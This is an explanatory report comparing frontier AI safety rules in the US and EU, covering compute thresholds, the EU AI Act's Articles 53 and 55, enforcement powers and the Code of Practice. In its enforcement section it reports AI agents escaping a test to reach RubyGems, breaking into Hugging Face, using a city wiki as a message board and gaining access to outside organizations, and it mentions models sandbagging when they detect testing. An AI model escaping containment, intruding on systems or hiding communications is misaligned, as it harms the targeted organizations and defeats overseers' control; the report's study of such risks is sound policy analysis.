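# Minimum obligations for frontier AI developers in US and EU rules

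## What frontier AI rules regulate and where they came from

Frontier AI rules are laws, bills and voluntary commitments that set out what developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models must do to keep those models from causing severe harm. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have such laws, and members of Congress have drafted several more. The rules apply mainly to the companies that build the models, and much less to the businesses and people who use them. The American texts cover a few kinds of disaster, in which a model helps someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with hardly any human involvement, or escapes its developer's control. The EU's rules also cover other harms, such as large-scale manipulation.

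*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary texts as they stood in mid-2026. It found four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, assess the risks of each model, reduce those risks, and publish the framework, with redactions if needed. A baseline obligation is a duty that every covered developer must meet, even if a rule adds other duties for some of them.

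### Training, weights and compute

A general-purpose AI model begins as billions of numbers with random values. In training, software repeatedly runs text and other data through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. The finished numbers are the model weights. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model, and can also retrain it to remove its developer's safeguards. Lawmakers therefore worry about stolen weights even before the thief uses them. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights a reportable incident even if no one was harmed.

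Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, not the number per second. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Most American texts define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A data center that can do 10^20 operations a second would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, at full theoretical speed. Real training runs take longer because they don't use all of that capacity.

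Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but nobody can measure that until the model exists. Training compute is a convenient substitute because developers know the figure in advance, since they have to pay for the hardware, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), openly used compute this way. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" by abilities such as making it much easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons, or evading human control through deception. It then told the Secretary of Commerce to work out technical conditions for reporting and, until those existed, set a threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

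Revenue and spending thresholds limit the rules to companies that can afford lawyers, testers and auditors, and spare universities and start-ups. They have little to do with how dangerous a model is. California and New York set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, according to CSIS. The FRONTIER Act would combine revenue with money spent on AI development over three years, which is closer to what lawmakers worry about, since a company can spend billions on training before it earns much.

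All these stand-ins can miss a dangerous model that is small or cheap. Governor Gavin Newsom of California made this objection in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, the state's first frontier AI bill. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model with a reported cost of only $6 million, although CSIS notes that the full cost of the work behind it was probably much higher. The EU sets the threshold for its strictest duties ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and also lets its AI Office designate models below it. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds but not lower them. The official could therefore respond when cheaper hardware lets ordinary models cross the thresholds, but not when better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute.

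The choice of threshold considerably affects how many models are covered. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that three models exceed 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen fall between 10^25 and 10^26. The three models above 10^26 all date from 2025, so the count very likely misses newer models for which no outsider has a good estimate.

### The duties that recur

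The central document is the safety framework, a developer's written account of how it assesses and reduces severe risks. Some laws call it a frontier AI framework or a safety and security protocol. It covers the company's general practice, and the other duties mostly apply it to particular models. In a risk assessment, the developer tests a model for dangerous abilities and judges what harm they could cause. Mitigation is anything the developer does to reduce that risk, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring for misuse, limiting access or holding back the release. The developer publishes a transparency report with a new model, describing the model's uses, its limits and the results of the risk assessments.

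Other duties include incident reporting, which means telling an authority about an event such as a theft of weights or a loss of control, usually within a fixed time. Several American texts allow 15 days, or 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Security of weights means protecting them physically and digitally against theft, including by the company's own staff. Whistleblower protection forbids developers from punishing employees who warn the authorities about dangerous or unlawful practices.

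Outside evaluation is the loosest of these terms because it covers several jobs. An outside expert may test the model for dangerous abilities that the developer missed. A compliance audit checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework, without testing the model. An adequacy assessment evaluates whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough.

Suppose a framework promises that, before each release, company staff will spend two days asking the new model for help in making a dangerous virus, and that the company will hold the release if the model gives working instructions. A compliance auditor would check the records to see whether the two days of testing happened, what they found, and whether the release decision followed from the results. If the records are in order, the developer passes, because the audit holds it only to the framework it chose to write. An adequacy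 assessor would ask whether two days of questions from people who may not be biologists could reveal the danger at all, and could fail the same developer despite its perfect records.

The Illinois law requires a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by the Skadden lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The FRONTIER Act would require such an audit too. The very largest developers would also need an adequacy assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the government. Under the bill's standard, mitigation is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. This is much harder to judge than whether a test took place on the promised date, and two competent assessors could easily disagree.

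### Floors and ceilings

The US Congress can override state law on a subject, which lawyers call preemption, and it can choose how much to override. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states impose stricter rules, while a federal ceiling prevents them from going further. If Congress required one compliance audit a year, Illinois could require a second under a floor but not under a ceiling.

Much of the American argument over frontier AI is about whether states may go beyond federal rules. When House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026, Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained to Roll Call (2026) that it takes the existing floor and "turns it into a federal ceiling". The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would set a ceiling for the subjects it covers.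 According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, states could impose no new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting, and the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws by name. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for businesses that use AI.

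The usual argument for a federal ceiling is that companies should not have to follow a different rule in every state. The strength of that argument depends on how much the state laws differ, and two law firms disagree about this for the same three statutes. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the laws substantially harmonized and thinks they already amount to a national standard in practice, since the large developers operate in all three states. If Davis Wright Tremaine is right, the lack of a federal law currently places only a modest burden on companies, and a ceiling would mainly block stricter laws that states have not yet passed.

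The White House has pushed for preemption as well. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. That December President Trump signed an order titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). A president cannot repeal a state statute by order, so this one works indirectly. CSIS describes a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and possible limits on federal funds for states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous.

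### From pledges to statutes

Most of the recurring duties began as voluntary commitments. On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments at the White House, which the policy archive AGORA lists as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Among other things, the companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly what their systems could and could not do. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, joined in September, and the White House described the commitments as a "bridge to government action".

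The text set no deadlines or penalties, and companies seem to have complied unevenly. The Longterm Wiki, a machine-written and therefore weak source, gives the first seven companies an average compliance score of 69% and the eight that followed about 45%. The promise to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for model weights appeared almost unchanged in an international text the next year.

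Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, was the first of these instruments with legal force. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Companies training models above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those to the government too. The reporting section did not require anyone to publish a safety framework, and it gave officials no way to stop a release.

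President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its 10^26 threshold is still the reference point for most state bills, according to CSIS. In June 2026, after Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities, Executive Order 14409 revived part of the earlier order's approach. It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under its text in the Federal Register, the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. Arnold & Porter, in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), still considers it a notable departure for an administration that had favored deregulation.

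The safety framework has a separate origin. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East had each agreed to write a framework. Their *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024) went well beyond the White House text. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and publish the result before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds. But the companies set their own thresholds, and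 nobody had the power to enforce them.

Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)*. An undated list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes six signatories that had published nothing, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, and notes that IBM had only summarized its existing practices. CSIS cites a watchdog's scorecard that gave Anthropic a B– for keeping the Seoul commitments and the other leading developers a C or worse.

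By the time state legislators began writing frontier AI laws, the larger companies were already doing a version of what those laws would require. CSIS observes that the bills that mirrored industry practice passed and the more demanding ones failed. For companies that had already published a framework, the main change was that breaking their own promises could now have legal consequences. The laws changed more for companies that had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework.

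### The instruments and their status

In the latest available records, Congress had not moved beyond proposals. The bill tracker LegiScan, in *US HB9925* (2026), lists no action on the FRONTIER Act between its referral to two House committees on July 23, 2026, and September. Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would create a duty of care (a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm), let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the earlier House draft with state law, remains useful mainly as background to the FRONTIER Act.

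| Instrument | Kind | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July and September 2023) | Voluntary | Fifteen companies joined in 2023; no means of enforcement |
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Federal order | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024) | Voluntary | Twenty signatories; twelve companies had published policies by December 2025 |
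| EU AI Act (June 2024) | EU law | Binding |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Voluntary code under the AI Act | Applies to the companies that signed it |
| California SB 1047 | State bill | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | State law | Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | State law | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025; amendments followed |
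| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Federal order | Offers developers a voluntary route to government testing |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | House discussion draft | Its sponsors moved on to the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | State law | Governor Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | House bill | In committee since July 23, 2026 (record of September 2026) |
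| Senate draft (September 2026) | Draft under negotiation | Talks had stalled by September 29, 2026 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies signed it with President Trump on September 29, 2026 |

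## The EU AI Act and its two tiers of duties

The European Union adopted the EU AI Act in June 2024. It is the oldest of the binding laws on frontier AI and covers far more models than the American laws do. Most of the Act concerns AI systems with particular uses, such as screening job applicants, but one chapter deals with the general-purpose models those systems can be built on. Article 53 sets duties for every company that offers such a model in the EU. Article 55 adds duties for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces both articles through its AI Office.

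### Article 53: every general-purpose model

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text including the July 2026 amendments, contains four duties. A developer must keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must give companies that build the model into their own products the information they need to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own duties under the Act. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

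The copyright duty depends on an older EU directive, which lets rights holders opt their works out of data mining. A newspaper can do this with a machine-readable notice on its website, and the developer's policy must include a way to find and respect such notices.

Many summaries of the Act give a shorter list. Even the European Commission's fact page, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, leaves out the information for downstream firms. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) gives a longer list that adds cooperating with the authorities and, for companies based outside the EU, appointing a representative inside it.

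Annexes to the Act set minimum contents for the technical documentation and the downstream information, so those two duties are fairly concrete. The others are looser. The training summary has to be "sufficiently detailed", and the template only partly settles how much detail that means. Under the copyright policy, developers must use state-of-the-art technology to find reservations of rights, but the article sets no acceptable rate of missed notices. The downstream duty also requires developers to give their customers a good understanding of the model while protecting trade secrets, but the text doesn't settle what happens when a customer needs information the developer considers secret.

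Article 53 does little about safety directly. A developer could comply fully with the article by documenting a dangerous model and publishing an honest summary of its training data.

### Article 55: models with systemic risk

*Article 55* adds safety duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that could arise from a model's development, release or use. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

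The definition printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* describes systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the abilities of the most capable models, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread widely through products built on those models. The effect may come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control, manipulation that harms people, violations of fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The inclusion of manipulation and fundamental rights makes this list considerably broader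 than the American ones.

The biggest gap in Article 55 is that it sets no level of acceptable risk. Suppose a company finds that its new model can break into poorly defended computer networks, and adds a filter that stops 95% of requests for such help. The company has assessed and mitigated the risk, but whether it has done enough depends on how many people will try, how much damage each success does, and how much of that damage Europeans should have to tolerate. The article doesn't address any of these. Its other duties have smaller gaps of the same kind. "Without undue delay" sets no specific deadline, and an "adequate" level of cybersecurity could mean protection against a careless employee or against a foreign intelligence service.

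Article 55 also does not require a developer to write or publish a safety framework, the central document of the American laws. That requirement comes from the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary text that turns the article into specific measures and reporting deadlines. Article 55(2), reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, lets developers use an approved code to show compliance until the EU has a harmonized technical standard. A developer that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

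### Which models and companies the Act covers

The Act defines a general-purpose model without a compute threshold, so the Commission set one in its July 2025 guidelines. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A weather-forecasting model trained with the same compute would not qualify. The test is only indicative. Its compute threshold is a thousandth of the usual American one, and a data center running at 10^20 operations a second would reach it in about 17 minutes.

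A model falls under Article 55 as well if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 operations, which would take about 28 hours in the same data center. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue, under Article 52, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of a particular characteristic. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

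The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, abilities and number of users. Designation allows the Act to cover small but dangerous models, but only if somebody notices the danger, whereas the presumption applies automatically. The Commission also publishes a list of models with systemic risk and can change the thresholds, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains.

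Many European companies modify existing models and never train their own. Under the guidelines, such a company generally becomes responsible for a new model only if its modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^24 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^24, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. A Commission spokesperson said in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that companies making small changes should not be "unduly burdened". But a modification below this threshold can still be dangerous. A company could remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original compute. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge notes, however, that the Commission can still assess individual cases.

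Developers of open-source models do not have to provide technical documentation or downstream information, but they still need a copyright policy and a public training summary. To qualify, they must publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a license that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Making money from the model can end the exemption. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* gives the examples of charging for commercial use and collecting users' personal data for anything beyond security. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so the most capable open models carry the same duties as closed ones. That makes sense for safety, since nobody can recall published weights.

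### When the duties apply, and what the Digital Omnibus changed

Both sets of duties have applied since August 2, 2025. For models already on the market by then, Article 111(3) of the Act as adopted in 2024 gives developers until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers to investigate and punish began on August 2, 2026, so for the first year a developer could break the rules without risking a fine.

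The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments adopted as Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on July 27, six days before those powers began, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, starting December 2, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act is already changing* reports that the package gave the AI Office sole authority over some AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

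The Omnibus seems to have left model developers' duties unchanged. The Commission's official text labels passages that the Omnibus amended, and Article 53 has no such label. Enforcement of Article 55 began on the original date.

### The Commission's powers

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the Commission's powers over AI developers. The Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91, and can evaluate a model itself or have experts do so under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can order a developer to comply, reduce a risk, restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Before issuing such an order, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

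Article 101 allows the Commission to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, sets out the details of evaluation. Officials may ask for the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, and any level of access that the developer's own employees have. They may also require the developer to stop logging what they do. The stated reason is to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that could watch the tests could also prepare its model for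 them. When choosing outside experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with developers in the previous twelve months. Few outside evaluators have ever had this much access. Such an evaluation is closer to an adequacy assessment than to a compliance audit, because officials can test the model as well as review the paperwork.

The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market as an interim measure, even before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. In an ordinary case, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, normally up to a maximum of ten years.

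The AI Office has few staff for this work. In July 2026 it had 145, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The EU also faces political pressure. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation.

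### What the AI Office has done so far

The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions on Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some makers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing the weights, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, after many developers had published thin summaries of their training data or none at all. A company that ignores a first request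 gets a second, and then risks a fine.

The requests came after a summer in which AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had broken into real computer systems. In July an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a corporate blog post. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Cornelißen writes that OpenAI had filed a report about the wiki incident, but the Commission wouldn't disclose when, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks.

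In another incident, OpenAI's models escaped a test in May and reached RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and the Commission admitted that OpenAI had failed to file the report the Act required, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). If the Commission's reading is right, this is the clearest breach of Article 55 so far. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, made the attack public, which exposes a weakness of incident reporting, since a regulator that depends on reports may not know when one is missing.

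On September 11 a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. In October the Commission confirmed that it was questioning the two companies at the center of the incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained access to three outside organizations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post based on the Euronews report, the companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient. The requests Virkkunen described closely match those made in August, so they may not be a second round.

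No fine or order against a model had been made public by early December 2026. Four months is a short time for a regulator that must hear a company before fining it, but a case over the missing RubyGems report would be fairly simple to bring.

### Models still in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a legal defense, because their agents escaped during tests. The Act is product legislation, as the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori told Soares, and its central concepts are placing a product on the market and putting it into service. A model in testing may not have been placed on the market or put into service. The Commission, however, says the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run.

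The wording of Article 55 supports the Commission's position on the duties, since it expressly includes risks from a model's development. The rules on internal use also offer some support. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company can sometimes use its own model internally without placing it on the market, but that this exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. A company that uses such a model internally may therefore already fall under the Act, although testing a model is not quite the same as using it.

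The remedies are harder to apply to a model that was never on the market, because there is nothing to withdraw. The Commission could block its later release or fine the company, but neither would necessarily stop a dangerous test in progress. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the offending model and moved to another. Pandit would rather have the regulator specify safeguards, such as cutting off internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

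### Are the duties too vague or too heavy?

The complaint about vagueness is largely fair. A developer can't tell from Article 55 how much testing is enough or how much risk may remain, yet it can be fined 3% of its turnover if it guesses wrong. The category of models covered is also loosely defined. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission has broad leeway to decide which models match "the most advanced", a standard that lawmakers left open because they expected it to change.

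Defenders of the Act's general wording usually argue that precise rules would have become outdated. A list of required tests written in 2024 would probably have omitted an agent that breaks out of its test environment to attack another company, but a general duty to assess and mitigate risk covers it. Developers who want more certainty can follow the Code of Practice. This is a good argument for general wording, but that wording leaves much of the decision about what developers must do to the Commission and the people who wrote the code, rather than to elected lawmakers. It also gives companies that have not signed the code, such as Meta, less certainty than those that have.

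Vague duties are also hard for the regulator to enforce. The Commission can easily prove that a training summary or incident report is missing. To punish a company for weak mitigation, it would have to show that the safeguards were inadequate under a standard with no numerical threshold, against a company that knows the model far better. The AI Office will probably enforce the documentation and reporting duties first, although most of the danger comes from breaches that are harder to prove.

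The argument that the duties are too heavy is strongest for small companies with closed models. A start-up that trains a model with 10^23 operations can owe all four Article 53 duties, even if nobody considers the model dangerous. But these duties mainly involve keeping and sharing records, and open-source developers are exempt from two of them. The expensive duties fall mainly on developers of the few models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and most large developers had already promised to test their models and secure the weights.

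## The EU Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns the broad duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act into steps a company can follow. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the European Commission published it on July 10, 2025. The Transparency chapter provides a form for documenting a model, and the Copyright chapter gives practical ways to meet the Act's copyright duty. Both cover every general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

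### What a signature does

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the voluntary Code as a way to show compliance with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the same duties.

For signatories, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code, according to its *General FAQ*. Signatories therefore have a good idea of what officials will ask, while other companies may find out only during an investigation whether the Commission accepts their methods. A company can sign at any time. It can also opt out of a chapter, but it then loses this advantage for the duties that chapter covers.

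Signing the Code does not give a company a safe harbor (protection from liability for those who meet a stated standard). Under the Code's terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission could find that a company took every step in the Code and still broke Article 55. A company that breaks a promise in the Code has not automatically broken the law, but it has lost its easiest defense against a fine.

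Signing also doesn't oblige a company to give the Commission access to its model. According to the privacy association IAPP, a Commission spokesperson said in May 2026 that the Commission would obtain access to Anthropic's Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. Anthropic had signed the Code, but the Commission still needed its powers under the Act to require access.

### Who signed and who refused

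By September 2026, 21 companies had signed all three chapters. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow innovation or delay approvals, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

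The list has become shorter. Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies when the Commission first published it in August 2025. Accexible was on the list in April 2026 but was gone by September, and the Commission's page gives no reason. This probably matters little for safety, because the large companies Kroet named are all still on the list.

xAI signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. It cited legal uncertainties and said the text went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as ITPro reported. Large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either. Even so, the Commission says most of the companies with the most advanced models have signed the Code and are carrying it out.

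### The framework and the risks it must cover

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out ten commitments. The developer must first write a safety framework. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model has reached or will reach the systemic-risk threshold, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It must then send the full text to the AI Office within five business days.

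The framework explains when the company will test a model during training, how much risk it will accept, and what safeguards it would need as the model's abilities grow. It also includes a forecast of when the company will have a model in a higher risk category than any it has built. The forecast can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities. Even a rough one could give the AI Office some time to prepare.

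At least once a year after release, the company must review whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed the framework. A serious incident or a major change in how the company builds models can require an earlier review. An adequacy assessment and a compliance audit would cover the same two questions, but the Code lets the company answer them itself.

Next, the developer identifies the systemic risks of the particular model. Four are compulsory:

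- helping someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack
- humans losing the ability to direct, change or shut down the model
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulating large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions

The developer must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include privacy, the environment, the concentration of power and animal welfare. The developer decides which of these risks are systemic for its model, so two companies with similar models could produce quite different lists. For each risk on its list, the developer then writes scenarios describing how the harm might occur.

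### Testing the model

The developer combines these scenarios with background research and test results to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". Allowing words is understandable, since nobody has good data on how often AI will help cause a pandemic, but it will make companies' estimates hard to compare.

The rules on testing are more exact. Testers must try to draw out the model's abilities at least as skillfully as the attackers in the scenarios would, and give it the tools it is likely to have in real use. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately performs badly because it has detected that it is being tested. The testing team needs suitable access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because testers can learn little about a model's knowledge of viruses if it refuses to discuss them.

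Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and test methods. The imaginary developer whose staff spent two days asking about viruses would therefore struggle to defend its tests, even if it had kept every promise in its framework.

### The external evaluation rule

Signatories must also have outside evaluators test the model for systemic risks before release. The evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the developer and have experience in the relevant field and in testing models. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time. It chooses the evaluators but must explain its choice to the AI Office.

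A developer can skip external evaluation if its new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that qualifies as a safe reference. For example, a company releasing a smaller version of a model it has already assessed can use this exception if the smaller model scores at most negligibly higher on relevant tests, poses no materially different danger, and has no known change in design or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. A new flagship model will usually score higher and so need external evaluation.

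The weak point is the choice of reference model. Normally that model must have gone through the Code's full assessment, but a model that was on the market before July 2025 can qualify without it, as long as the developer knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. As models improve, fewer new ones will score low enough to benefit from a comparison with these older models.

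The other exception applies when the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The Code does not specify how much weight to give this uncertainty. A developer could cite a shortage of experts and release its model after only internal testing, but it would have to justify this in its report to the AI Office.

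Even with these exceptions, the rule was controversial. Companies argued that it went beyond the AI Act, according to CSIS. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

The text of the Act supports the companies' objection, since it requires evaluation but lets developers do it themselves. However, the Code can't add a legal duty, and a company that objects can decline to sign and defend its internal testing on its merits. The main pressure to follow the Code comes from the Commission, which will probably compare any alternative with what signatories do.

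Bengio's argument about incentives is persuasive. A company that has spent heavily on a model loses money with every week of delay, and has a reason to stop testing once the results look good. Outside evaluators have less reason to stop, but they only report what the model can do. The company still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Deciding whether to proceed

The developer must base that decision on criteria that it has set and justified in its framework. For each compulsory risk, it must define measurable tiers based mainly on the model's abilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For cyberattacks, a developer might put a model that can break into a poorly defended office network in one tier and a model that can break into a bank in the next. It might release the weaker model with monitoring and offer the stronger one only to security firms.

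A company must also leave a safety margin, since tests can miss a model's abilities and users can get around safeguards. If the line for the bank tier were success in five of ten attempts, the company might treat a model that succeeded four times as having crossed it.

A signatory may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, limit or withdraw the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment before it proceeds. Companies made a similar promise in Seoul in 2024. The Code's commitment covers development as well as release, but the full assessment is not required until just before release. During training, the developer can rely on lighter tests at points it chooses.

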